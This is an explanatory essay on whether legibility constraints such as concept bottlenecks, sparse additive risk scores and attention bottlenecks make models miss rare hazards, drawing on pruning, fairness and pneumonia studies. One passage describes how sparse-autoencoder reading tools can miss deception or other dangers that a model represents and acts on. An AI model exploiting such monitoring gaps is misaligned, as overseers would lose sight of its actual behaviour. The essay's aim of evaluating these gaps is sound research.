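# Do Interpretability Constraints Give AI Models Blind Spots?

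## What a legibility constraint is and how it could create a blind spot

Interpretable machine learning research tries to make AI models that people can follow. Some methods explain a model after training, while others restrict it in advance. For instance, a model may be allowed only a few input variables or required to base its decisions on a list of named concepts, so that a doctor or an auditor can trace how it reached a result. A legibility constraint is any restriction of this kind, whether on the model itself or on a tool people use to read it. The restriction also affects what the model learns from its data, so a more readable model might miss things that a less readable one would detect.

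A hypothetical monitor checks photographs of building sites for hazards. It first fills in a checklist of forty named conditions, such as a missing guardrail or a worker without a helmet, and then decides from the checklist alone, so that inspectors can see why it raises an alarm. In a test on 100,000 photographs, 10,000 of which show a hazard, it catches 8,980 of the hazards (89.8%). An ordinary neural network trained on the same photographs as the monitor catches 9,000 (90.0%). But 100 of the hazard photographs show a trench wall that has begun to bulge, and the checklist has no entry for that. The network catches 90 of these, while the monitor catches 70, mostly in photographs that also happen to show a listed fault.

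The monitor is invented, but its circumstances are common. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for construction-safety systems, describes large inspection archives as full of redundant material, with a long tail of rare hazards that matter in use. A bulging trench wall is a peripheral hazard, a danger that is rare, small, or outside what the task normally requires a model to notice. The network is the matched baseline, an unconstrained model with the same data and similar overall accuracy, so any remaining difference probably comes from the constraint. The monitor has a blind spot, a class of inputs on which it misses something the matched baseline detects, even though its overall scores look normal. Whether real legibility constraints create blind spots, and whether they do so more often than they help, is an empirical question.

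### Inductive bias and the forms a constraint takes

A finite set of examples does not determine how a model should treat new cases, because many rules fit the training data equally well. A learning method therefore has to prefer some rules over others. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts. It is now usually called inductive bias. Learning requires it, but a particular bias can still be a poor one, since at least one of the rules that fit the data gets every new case wrong, according to the same review.

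A legibility constraint is an inductive bias that designers choose to make a model easier for people to understand. Risk scores limit the number of variables. A doctor or judge adds up points for a handful of facts about a person and looks up the risk in a table. Some agents that act on camera images limit how much of each image they use. They select a few small patches and choose their actions using only those, so a person can see exactly which patches a decision used.

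A concept bottleneck model, such as the building-site monitor, first predicts named concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. Some driving systems similarly turn the scene into a list of vehicles and pedestrians and plan from that list. A disentanglement penalty is a looser constraint, a term in the training objective that pushes a model to store independent factors of its data, such as an object's colour and position, in separate coordinates. People can then vary one coordinate and see what changes.

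Sparsity requires that only a few variables, weights or activations be non-zero. Researchers have trained language models with most weights at zero, so that a computation runs through few enough connections to trace. They also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite another model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction matches something a person can name.

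Some legibility constraints are hard limits and others are preferences, and the difference matters for blind spots. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts restriction biases, which remove solutions, with soft inductive biases, which penalise some solutions without ruling any out. In his polynomial example, a model limited to second-degree curves can never fit a more complicated pattern, however much data it gets. A model that can use terms up to the fifteenth degree, with a larger penalty on each higher power, fits a simple curve to simple data and a more complicated one when the data require it. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, this penalised polynomial matched or beat the alternatives at every amount of data.

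A checklist with no entry for trench walls is an example of a hard limit. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned early on that a learner with a fixed and unsuitable language may be unable to describe a new concept, and so unable to learn it. A penalty discourages the learner from using the concept but still allows it.

### The readable models as a subset of all models

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) formalizes the accuracy question without needing to define interpretability. Let H be the set of all classifiers under consideration, and let H_I be the subset that some judge accepts as interpretable, such as decision trees below a certain depth. The risk R(h) of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source as the training data. Its empirical risk is the share of training cases it mislabels. Enforcing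 interpretability then means choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical risk from H_I instead of from H.

Every member of H_I is also a member of H, and several results follow from that alone. The lowest risk available in H_I is at least as high as the lowest risk in H:

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

The same inequality holds for the training error. A constraint can leave the best achievable fit where it was or make it worse, and it can never improve it. Any gain has to come from the other source of error, the limited supply of data. A learner with few examples may pick a classifier that fits them by luck and then fails on new cases. The worst possible gap between training error and true error is no larger over H_I than over H, because the smaller set offers fewer ways to be lucky. The risk of the classifier that the learner ends up with is the sum of two parts:

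risk = lowest risk in the class + estimation error

The estimation error is the distance between the learner's choice and the best choice in its class, and for a learner that minimises training error it is at most twice that worst gap. Suppose the best unconstrained classifier has a risk of 5% and limited data add 6 points, for a total of 11%. The best readable classifier has a risk of 8%, but limited data add only 1 point, so its total is lower, at 9%. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data would cut the additions to 0.6 and 0.1 points. The unconstrained classifier would then have the lower risk, at 5.6% against 8.1%. This is why Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between readability and accuracy can occur.

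Requiring a readable rule can also increase computing time. One example is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast method can reliably find a low-error rule in that short form. A fast method exists if the learner may return an equivalent but much longer formula.

The model is limited because it treats readability as a yes-or-no property and the judge must decide what counts as readable without looking at the training sample. Wilson's work also weakens the half of the argument that favours small classes. He argues that measures of how much a class could fit, such as the VC dimension that Dziugaite and colleagues use, do not explain why very large networks generalise well, while bounds that account for the learner's bias towards certain solutions do. A large network biased towards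 simple solutions may therefore generalise from limited data much better than its size suggests. Wilson's argument does not affect the inequality about the best achievable fit.

### Why an average hides the cost

Risk, R(h), is an average over all cases, so a small group has little effect on it. It equals the sum of p_g × R_g(h) over all groups, where p_g is the share of inputs that belong to group g and R_g(h) is the error rate within that group. A small group also has little effect on recall, the share of true cases that a detector catches. In the example, bulging trenches make up 1% of the hazards, so losing 20 points of recall on them lowers overall recall by 0.2 points. They make up 0.1% of all photographs, so if the number of false alarms is unchanged, the same loss lowers accuracy by 0.02 points. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) similarly warns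 that when most records are harmless, a system that predicts risky behaviour by AI agents can have high accuracy while missing substantial risk.

*SafeBuild-Bench* recommends that evaluators report macro-recall, an average that gives each hazard category equal weight. This helps a little. With ten categories, the trench loss would lower the average by 2 points, but only if trenches are one of the categories.

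The weighting also applies during training. Suppose a feature for bulging trenches would lower the loss by 2 units on each photograph that shows one, and 0.1% of the training photographs do. The average loss falls by 0.002. If a penalty adds 0.005 to the training objective for each extra feature, a learner that minimises the total leaves this one out. Under a hard cap on the number of features, it loses its place to a feature that lowers the loss by only 0.02 on half of all photographs, because that lowers the average by 0.01. An unconstrained network has neither the penalty nor the cap, though it may still fail to learn the feature from so few examples.

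A small class of models can contain a good model for every group but no single model that is good for all of them. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) notes that a good predictor for one group may be very poor for another. A learner that must do well on all groups may therefore have to go outside the class.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved something similar about fairness. In their model, a simple rule groups people by a few attributes, ignores the others, and gives everyone in a group that group's average value. A college that stops reading essays, for example, gives an applicant with an excellent essay the same score as everyone else with the same grades. If such groups mix applicants of different merit and one population is at a disadvantage, there is always a more complex rule that is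 both more accurate and more equitable. Grouping can also hide hazards. If 200 photographs produce the same checklist and one of them shows a failing trench, all 200 receive a risk of 0.5%, which is too low to trigger most alarms. However, the theorem assumes the true values are known, so it doesn't establish whether a learner with limited data would find the better rule.

The best measurements of concentrated losses come from pruning, the removal of weights from a neural network to save memory and computing time. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and measured how each class's accuracy changed relative to the network's overall accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, but 170 classes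 shifted by a statistically significant amount relative to the average. At 90% pruning, 637 classes did. About 50 classes would pass the significance threshold by chance, so the count of 68 at 30% pruning means little, but the counts at 50% and 90% are far higher than chance would explain. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions with four methods. Under all four, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions than on common ones, although mild pruning with one method occasionally improved results for a class. The team also examined heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. They measured how closely the pruned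 model's maps matched the original's, and how much the model's confidence fell when they masked the highlighted regions. Neither measure followed the frequency of the disease, so these checks did not indicate which diseases the model had become worse at recognizing. Both teams studied pruning as compression, and neither found the pruned networks easier to read, so the results concern sparsity in general and bear only indirectly on legibility.

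### A test for blind spots

A low score on some rare category is not enough to establish that legibility caused a blind spot. The claim needs three findings together:

1. The constrained model misses the hazard.
2. A matched baseline catches it.
3. Neither the overall score nor the model's own explanation shows the miss.

Comparing a constrained model with a baseline helps avoid blaming the constraint for cases that are hard even without it. Hooker and colleagues collected the ImageNet photographs on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed. The unpruned network was right on only 39.81% of them, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. Human raters judged that a fifth of these photographs had a wrong or inadequate label. Disagreement on such images is weak evidence that the pruned network has lost an ability.

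The requirement about explanations separates a blind spot from a visible limitation. If the site monitor's report included the line "trench walls: not assessed", an inspector would know to check them. A driving agent that acts on ten image patches can at least display them. An omission becomes dangerous when the explanation appears complete, for example when a report lists forty conditions as checked and none as present.

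### The case for legible models

Unconstrained models have blind spots too, and legibility may be the best way to find them. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. The weak subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled or visually subtle, or to come with misleading correlates. A readable model would be expected to fail on the same kinds of subsets, so a failure there is little evidence that readability is to blame until someone has tested an unconstrained model on the same cases.

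Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes further and denies that simplicity generally reduces accuracy. The Rashomon effect, named by the statistician Leo Breiman, is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones, because simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. She draws on a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires in New York City from dispatchers' notes and from electrical records going back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The power engineers could read the logistic model, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem, which in Rudin's account made the predictions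 more accurate. Similarly, an inspector who reads the forty-item checklist might ask why trenches aren't on it.

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, typically with data in tables, and contrasts them with vision and language, where labels are close to certain and complex networks dominate. Her argument also doesn't guarantee that a readable model will catch peripheral hazards, since two models can both be 90% accurate overall while only one of them catches bulging trenches. The Rashomon effect lets designers pick a readable model that catches the hazard, provided that they measure how well each candidate detects it. Her position is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem because the theorem compares a simple rule with the best rule that exists, while she compares it with the best rule that anyone can learn from noisy data.

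### Models that act and tools that read them

A constraint on the acting model changes its behaviour. If a driving system plans from a list of objects and the list omits a fallen ladder, the car may hit the ladder. A constraint on a tool used to interpret the model changes what people learn about the model, but not how it behaves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, accordingly covers training that makes features, weights or attention sparse separately from tools that analyse a finished model.

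Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has a legibility constraint built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how its predictions pass through a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts, with a further channel for content that no listed concept covers. They compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the layer raised average loss by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The comparison is well matched, but a rare failure would barely affect average loss. Their definition of interpretability is more relevant to blind spots because it requires the model to report how much of each prediction the attributed concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share could alert a reader that something outside the list is affecting the prediction, but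 it would not identify what.

The sparse autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) are an example of a reading tool. They have up to 34 million dictionary entries, some of which correspond to deception and power-seeking, and were trained on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model from Anthropic. The language model itself had no sparsity requirement. If the dictionary lacks an entry for some danger, the model may still represent the danger and act on it, and a person who reads only the dictionary will not see it.

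The matched baseline for a constrained model is an unconstrained model with the same training data. For a sparse autoencoder, it is a dense probe, a small classifier that reads all of the same activations directly instead of through the autoencoder's dictionary of features. Madsen and colleagues object to probes as explanations because a successful probe shows that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it. This objection has less force when the probe is used to raise an alarm, because a detector only needs the information to be present. If the dense probe detects a hazard and a classifier restricted to the dictionary entries does not, the autoencoder has lost information needed to detect it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of such tools, and an overseer runs this risk by treating the list of active features as the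 model's whole state.

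## Risk scores that use few variables

A risk score that adds up points for a few facts about a person is a type of generalized additive model (GAM). Some GAMs use a handful of variables and others use dozens, but people can read both kinds. Comparing them helps distinguish what a model loses by using few variables from what it loses by having to be readable.

### How an additive model works

A GAM computes a risk by adding one contribution per variable:

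log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here p is the predicted probability, b is a baseline, and f_j is a curve that turns the value of variable j into points. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so any total of points gives a probability between 0 and 1. A reader can plot each curve to see how that variable affects the prediction. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

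In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a model of this kind to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its baseline is about −2.2 points, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds 0.35 points, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the score, the total is at least −0.85 and the risk is at least 30%. The model also includes ten pairs of variables, which a reader can view as heat maps.

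Boosting can learn the curves by building a model from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier trees. If every tree uses only one variable, each variable's trees add up to its curve. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) cycles through the variables in a fixed order, so each one is regularly used to fit the remaining errors. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a greedy version, EBM-BF ("best first"), which always adds the next tree for the variable that reduces the error most. When two variables carry overlapping information, the greedy version tends to rely on the stronger one and make little use of the weaker one.

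The greedy version, EBM-BF, favors using few variables but may still use every one. To measure how it differs from standard EBM, Chang and colleagues reduced each model to its baseline, restored its curves one at a time in order of usefulness, and recorded how fast the error fell. Their density measure is near 0 for a model that relies on very few variables and near 50 for one that relies on all of them evenly. Across ten datasets, it averaged 20.4 for EBM and 16.2 for EBM-BF.

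### Losses in small groups

Chang and colleagues examined two datasets group by group. COMPAS is used to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend, and Adult uses 1994 US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The two versions, EBM and EBM-BF, rank people about equally well, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On COMPAS, the AUC was 74.3% for EBM and 74.5% for EBM-BF. On Adult, it was 93.0% for EBM and 92.8% for EBM-BF.

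The team then compared cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the actual outcome. They also retrained EBM without the race variable to see how much of the change its removal alone could produce.

| Group | People | EBM loss | EBM-BF loss | Change with EBM-BF | Change when EBM lacks race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
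| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% | +1.39% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% | +0.15% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% | +0.02% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.37% | +0.98% |
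| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | +5.61% | +0.73% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.13% | +5.61% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% | +1.04% |

The COMPAS figures for the smallest groups are too fragile to support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that sparse GAMs can be unfair to rare subpopulations. If a model halves the probability it gives to what a person actually did, that person's loss rises by 0.69. The gap for Asian defendants is 0.030 per person, or 0.93 over all 31, so halving that probability for just two of them would more than account for it. For the 11 Native Americans, whose loss fell, the total change is only about a fifth as large as the change from halving it for one person. The team held out 15% of the data for testing in each of five random splits, so a typical test set would contain about five Asian defendants and one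 or two Native Americans. They give standard deviations for the overall AUC but none for the groups.

The result for "Other" in Adult is more reliable, since about ten halvings among 271 people would be needed to produce it. But percentages exaggerate changes in groups whose loss starts low. Women's loss on Adult rose by 7.39% and men's by 4.78%, yet the absolute increase was larger for men (0.015 against 0.011). Only "Other" stands out by that measure, with an increase about twice the overall one. Even so, the sparse model's loss for this group is still far below its loss for white people. Removing race from EBM raised the loss for "Other" by only 1.04%, so the greedy version must have left out something else that matters for this group, and the published comparison doesn't identify it.

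### When a penalty removes a rare variable

Chang and colleagues give another example of the danger, a variable that matters only for patients with a rare disease. They did not test this example, but the reasoning about the trench feature also applies to it.

McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, train sparse GAMs with a penalty of this kind, a fixed charge λ for every non-zero coefficient. A variable that needs one coefficient and lowers the loss by Δ for a share s of patients, and changes nothing for the rest, earns its place only if

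s × Δ > λ

Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk of death, but the 1% of patients with a certain condition have a risk of 50%. Including the condition would lower these patients' expected loss from 1.20 to 0.69, but it would lower the average loss over all patients by only 0.0051. If λ, the penalty for each variable, is 0.01, the model leaves the condition out. It would keep a variable that splits patients into two equal groups with risks of 5% and 15%, because that lowers the average loss by 0.0145. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition and 50 of them die, while the score predicts 10 deaths among them.

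The model can keep a variable that applies to only 1% of patients if the condition is deadly enough. If everyone with the condition died, the average gain would be 0.023 and the model would keep the variable. But the gain per patient can't exceed the model's current loss on that patient, which is 2.3 here. The model therefore drops a condition that affects fewer than about one patient in 230, even if it is always fatal.

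Collecting more data doesn't help if λ stays the same, because the average gain doesn't change. A designer could lower λ, but that would also admit many other variables. The designer could instead give patients with the condition extra weight in training, but that requires knowing about the condition in advance. In a dataset of 500 patients, though, only about five would have the condition, which is too few for a reliable estimate, so dropping the variable might be the safer choice.

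EBM-BF has no explicit penalty, but it adds variables in a similar order. It builds trees on the common variable first and uses the rare one only once the other gains have shrunk below 0.0051. EBM cycles through the variables, so the rare one gets a tree in every round.

### A flat curve for race

Sparsity can also make an explanation misleading when predictions barely change. On COMPAS, EBM's curves show clear effects for race and gender, while those of the greedy model, EBM-BF, show almost none. Race is correlated with other variables, and a model that concentrates on the strongest of these can reproduce much of the racial pattern without using race. Chang and colleagues give zip codes as an example of such a variable. Someone auditing EBM-BF might therefore miss the bias and conclude that race plays no part in its predictions, even though the flat curve describes the formula correctly.

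This evidence bears most directly on the last of the three findings that establish a blind spot, that the explanation doesn't reveal what the model missed. However, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the real causes of reoffending. The amount of sparsity also doesn't predict the problem. Two other additive models, Spline and FLAM, have densities of 17.3 and 17.2 on COMPAS, almost the same as EBM-BF's 17.0, yet both show an effect of race. Greedy selection among correlated variables is therefore more likely to be the cause than low density.

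### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule is both more accurate and more equitable. The theorem assumes that a simple rule sorts people into cells and scores each cell by its true average merit. Each cell fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others open, like a leaf of a decision tree, and at least one cell must contain people of different merit.

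The population contains an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Every combination of characteristics occurs in both, and group membership makes no difference to merit once the characteristics are known. Write μ(x, A) for the share of the population that has characteristics x and belongs to A. Disadvantage then means that whenever people with characteristics x have more merit than people with characteristics y,

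μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(y, A) / μ(y, D)

The theorem also assumes that different sets of people don't have equal average merit by coincidence. Under these conditions, for every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well at every admission rate, both in the average merit of the people it admits and in the share of them who come from D. For at least one rate, the second rule does strictly better on both measures.

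If the simple rule puts everyone in one cell, for instance, the rival admits the members of D with the highest merit first. This example also shows a limit of the theorem, because the rival may use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids, and may have to treat people with identical characteristics differently. The theorem also assumes a stronger form of disadvantage than lower average merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan constructed a population in which D has a lower average merit than A (0.174 against 0.182), but no rival beats a certain simple rule on both measures.

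A second theorem covers rules that ignore group membership. If such a rule lumps together people of different merit, adding group membership makes it more accurate but reduces group D's share of those admitted. Group membership becomes informative because it stands in for information the rule left out.

A cap on the number of variables can make this worse. In another of their constructions, an applicant is qualified if at least two of three characteristics are present. Suppose each characteristic is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, the groups are of equal size, and a college admits half of all applicants. If the college can use only one variable, choosing by any single characteristic gives a class that is 91.0% qualified, while admitting group A gives one that is 97.2% qualified. The best one-variable rule therefore uses group membership, even though it has no effect on whether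 an applicant is qualified. On COMPAS, by contrast, EBM-BF used other variables as proxies for race, so a short list of variables can either hide the role of a group label or favor using the label directly.

Neither theorem applies directly to GAMs, because an additive model doesn't assign each cell its true average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear approximations.

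### Sharp changes that smooth curves miss

Requiring a GAM's curves to be smooth can also hide patterns. Chang and colleagues examined MIMIC-II, a dataset on deaths in intensive care, which includes a measure of how well patients move oxygen from air into their blood. Staff usually don't take this reading for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. EBM and FLAM both show a sharp drop in risk at that value. Spline, which can only fit smooth curves, misses the drop. Its curve is distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimates the risk of patients in that range. Sparsity doesn't explain the error, because FLAM is one of the sparser methods in the comparison. It penalises differences between neighbouring points on a curve, which produces flat stretches with few jumps.

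The result was different for blood pressure, where EBM's curve dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Spline and FLAM both miss the dips. FLAM's penalty on jumps within a curve is a form of sparsity, and it may well have removed the dips.

A model that captures the drop at 332 isn't necessarily safer, because it gives a patient with a genuine reading of 332 the same low-risk points as the healthier patients whom nobody measured. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by giving "not measured" its own coefficient. They prove that filling in missing values, even correctly, can lower the best achievable accuracy, because the absence of a measurement may itself predict the outcome. Their model is also sparse, so a model with few coefficients can represent this pattern if its designers give it the right variable.

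Tree-based curves also have their own biases. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the EBM curve still jumped abruptly at 225. A jump in the curve is a reason to investigate, but it may be an artefact.

### Dense models that people can read

The main objection to treating Chang and colleagues' results as evidence against legibility is that EBM is itself legible. They compared two legible models and found that the sparser one was worse for some groups. A designer who wants legibility can choose the denser one. That choice doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since EBM's average AUC over the ten datasets was 86.6%, the same as for boosted trees that can combine variables and higher than the 85.5% for random forests.

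Three of the datasets about deaths in hospital were exceptions to the average, with an unconstrained model doing better than EBM. The gap was largest on MIMIC-II, where random forests reached 86.0% and EBM 83.4%, so the additive form itself may perform worse on such data. Chang and colleagues give losses by group only for versions of EBM, so we can't tell whether an unconstrained model would serve some groups better.

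Dense models also become harder to read as they grow. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor could look through all of them. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect one by one. For each patient, they instead displayed a sparse explanation made up of the six terms that raised the patient's risk most, and they warn that six terms can't fully describe a patient's case.

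This kind of sparsity is less likely to hide rare hazards, because the terms are ranked separately for each patient. A rare condition that raises the risk from 10% to 50% adds 2.2 points, so it would probably head the list for any patient who has it. An auditor who ranks terms by their effect on overall accuracy would find it near the bottom. One of the rankings that Caruana and colleagues suggest, by the largest contribution a term can make for any patient, would move it back towards the top.

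### Choosing among equally accurate models

Rudin replies, based on the Rashomon effect, that a short score needn't be a bad one. Pneumonia research offers an early example of the effect. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) found that their models' error rates were within 1% of one another, and that the models differed more in how many variables they used.

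The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) point out how much the predictions of models in this set can differ. If the best model is wrong on 10% of cases, another with the same error rate may disagree with it on as many as 20%, because the two may be wrong on entirely different cases.

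Langlade and colleagues studied scoring systems, which add whole-number points and compare the total with a threshold. They used an optimisation program to find the most and least favourable treatment that any sufficiently accurate score could give a group. The range was wide even among scores that lost less than 1% of training accuracy, which supports Rudin, but it narrowed as the scores got shorter. On data about credit-card defaults in Taiwan, scores with up to 15 coefficients could flag women up to 18.5 percentage points more often than men, or men up to 7.7 points more often than women. With at most nine coefficients and the same accuracy requirement, every score flagged women more often than men, by 1.7 to 9.8 points. On COMPAS, scores with five coefficients flagged African Americans at a rate at least 18.7 points above everyone else's, even under a looser accuracy requirement.

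These limits are averages over five training samples of only 500 people each, and they vary a good deal. The standard deviation behind the 1.7-point figure is 11 points, so a fair nine-coefficient score may well exist for some samples. The results also depend on how fairness is measured. Under the looser requirement, scores with fewer than 20 coefficients on Adult always predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, but a gap in these rates doesn't mean that a model has a blind spot. Equal opportunity, the difference in recall between groups, is a closer measure of blind spots, and by that measure short scores could still favour women.

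More flexible models left more room to favour one sex over the other. On the credit data, decision diagrams with only four decision points could favour either sex with almost no loss of accuracy. These diagrams resemble decision trees, but their branches can rejoin. Each decision point can combine many variables, so a diagram with four of them isn't necessarily easy to read.

Finding a fair model usually takes a deliberate search. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is typically much less fair than the fairest one in it. Their set includes every possible way of labelling the cases, and some of its members may be impossible to learn in practice, so the size of the gap may differ for real models. They also describe a legal reason to search. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers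 lending, housing and employment, a company can be liable if a less discriminatory model would have met its business needs. Such a search requires a named group and enough data to measure how a model affects it, which is feasible for sex or race but much harder for a hazard that nobody has listed.

### The asthma pattern

Readable curves can help find hazards of that kind. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed hospital care, so that the rest could recover at home. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

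The rule matched the data but was dangerous as a guide to treatment. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that classified them as low-risk might have recommended sending them home. The project's members assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, in which they could adjust the weight for asthma by hand.

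Caruana and colleagues later fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. It learned the asthma pattern again, and its curves also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project hadn't noticed. An expert can erase or redraw such a curve without retraining the model. Legibility didn't reduce accuracy in this case, since the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests.

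Tests on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. People could find it because the model was legible. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The case doesn't meet the test for a blind spot caused by legibility, since the less readable models presumably shared the error.

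Sparsity could undo this benefit. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a greedy model might attribute part of the asthma effect to these variables, much as it attributed the effect of race to other variables on COMPAS. The reader would then find no suspicious asthma curve to correct. Deleting the asthma variable before training could have the same result, since Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves change when a correlated variable is removed. Chang and colleagues fitted both versions of EBM to the pneumonia data, and the greedy one had a much lower density (20.6 against 29.7) and nearly the same AUC (84.7% against 85.3%). Checking whether the greedy version keeps the asthma curve would test this directly, but their detailed comparison covers only COMPAS and Adult.

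## A driving agent that sees ten image patches

Unlike a risk score, which leaves out variables once, during training, an agent with an attention bottleneck chooses which few parts of the image to keep in every camera frame. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built such an agent for simulated driving. They modeled it on inattentional blindness, people's tendency to miss things in plain sight while concentrating on something else. They hoped that restricting the agent to what its task requires would make it easier to understand and harder to distract. The same restriction might make it miss a danger that the task doesn't normally involve.

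### How the agent selects patches

The main test is CarRacing, a video game with a view from above in which a car follows a randomly generated track. The car earns 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 points per time step. Researchers consider the game solved when an agent averages more than 900 points over 100 runs. At each step, the agent of Tang and colleagues does the following:

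1. It shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7-by-7 window across it, 4 pixels at a time. The window has 23 positions in each direction, which gives 529 overlapping patches. Each patch consists of 147 numbers (49 pixels in three colours).
2. It scores the patches by self-attention, a calculation that compares every patch with every other.
3. It keeps the K patches with the highest scores, where K is 10, and drops the other 519.
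4. It passes the row and column of each selected patch's centre to a controller, a small recurrent network with 16 units. From these 20 numbers and its memory of earlier frames, the controller sets the steering, acceleration and brake.

The comparison in the second step works like a vote:

A = softmax(X W_k (X W_q)ᵀ / √147)

X is a table with one row per patch, and W_k and W_q are learned matrices that each reduce the 147 numbers in a row to 4. Softmax turns each row of A into positive shares that add up to 1. A_ij is the share of patch i's vote that goes to patch j, so the sum of column j is the importance of patch j.

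The agent has only 3,667 learned numbers. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, doesn't work well with a hard cut-off after the tenth patch, so Tang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of the agent and moves towards those that score best.

The agent is readable because the ten patch locations are all the controller receives about the current frame. A viewer can see them all by drawing ten white squares on the image. In CarRacing, the squares mostly lie along the edge of the road and shift to a bend before the car steers into it. They cover at most 490 of the 9,216 pixels, or 5.3% of the image.

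However, the controller receives only the patches' positions, not what they show. It can't distinguish a patch containing a rock from one containing a kerb if they have the same position and rank. The design works as long as the attention step keeps selecting the same kinds of things. Tang and colleagues note that the agent could also give the controller a patch's colours or other image features, but they chose positions for simplicity. *Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022) keeps the positions-only design.

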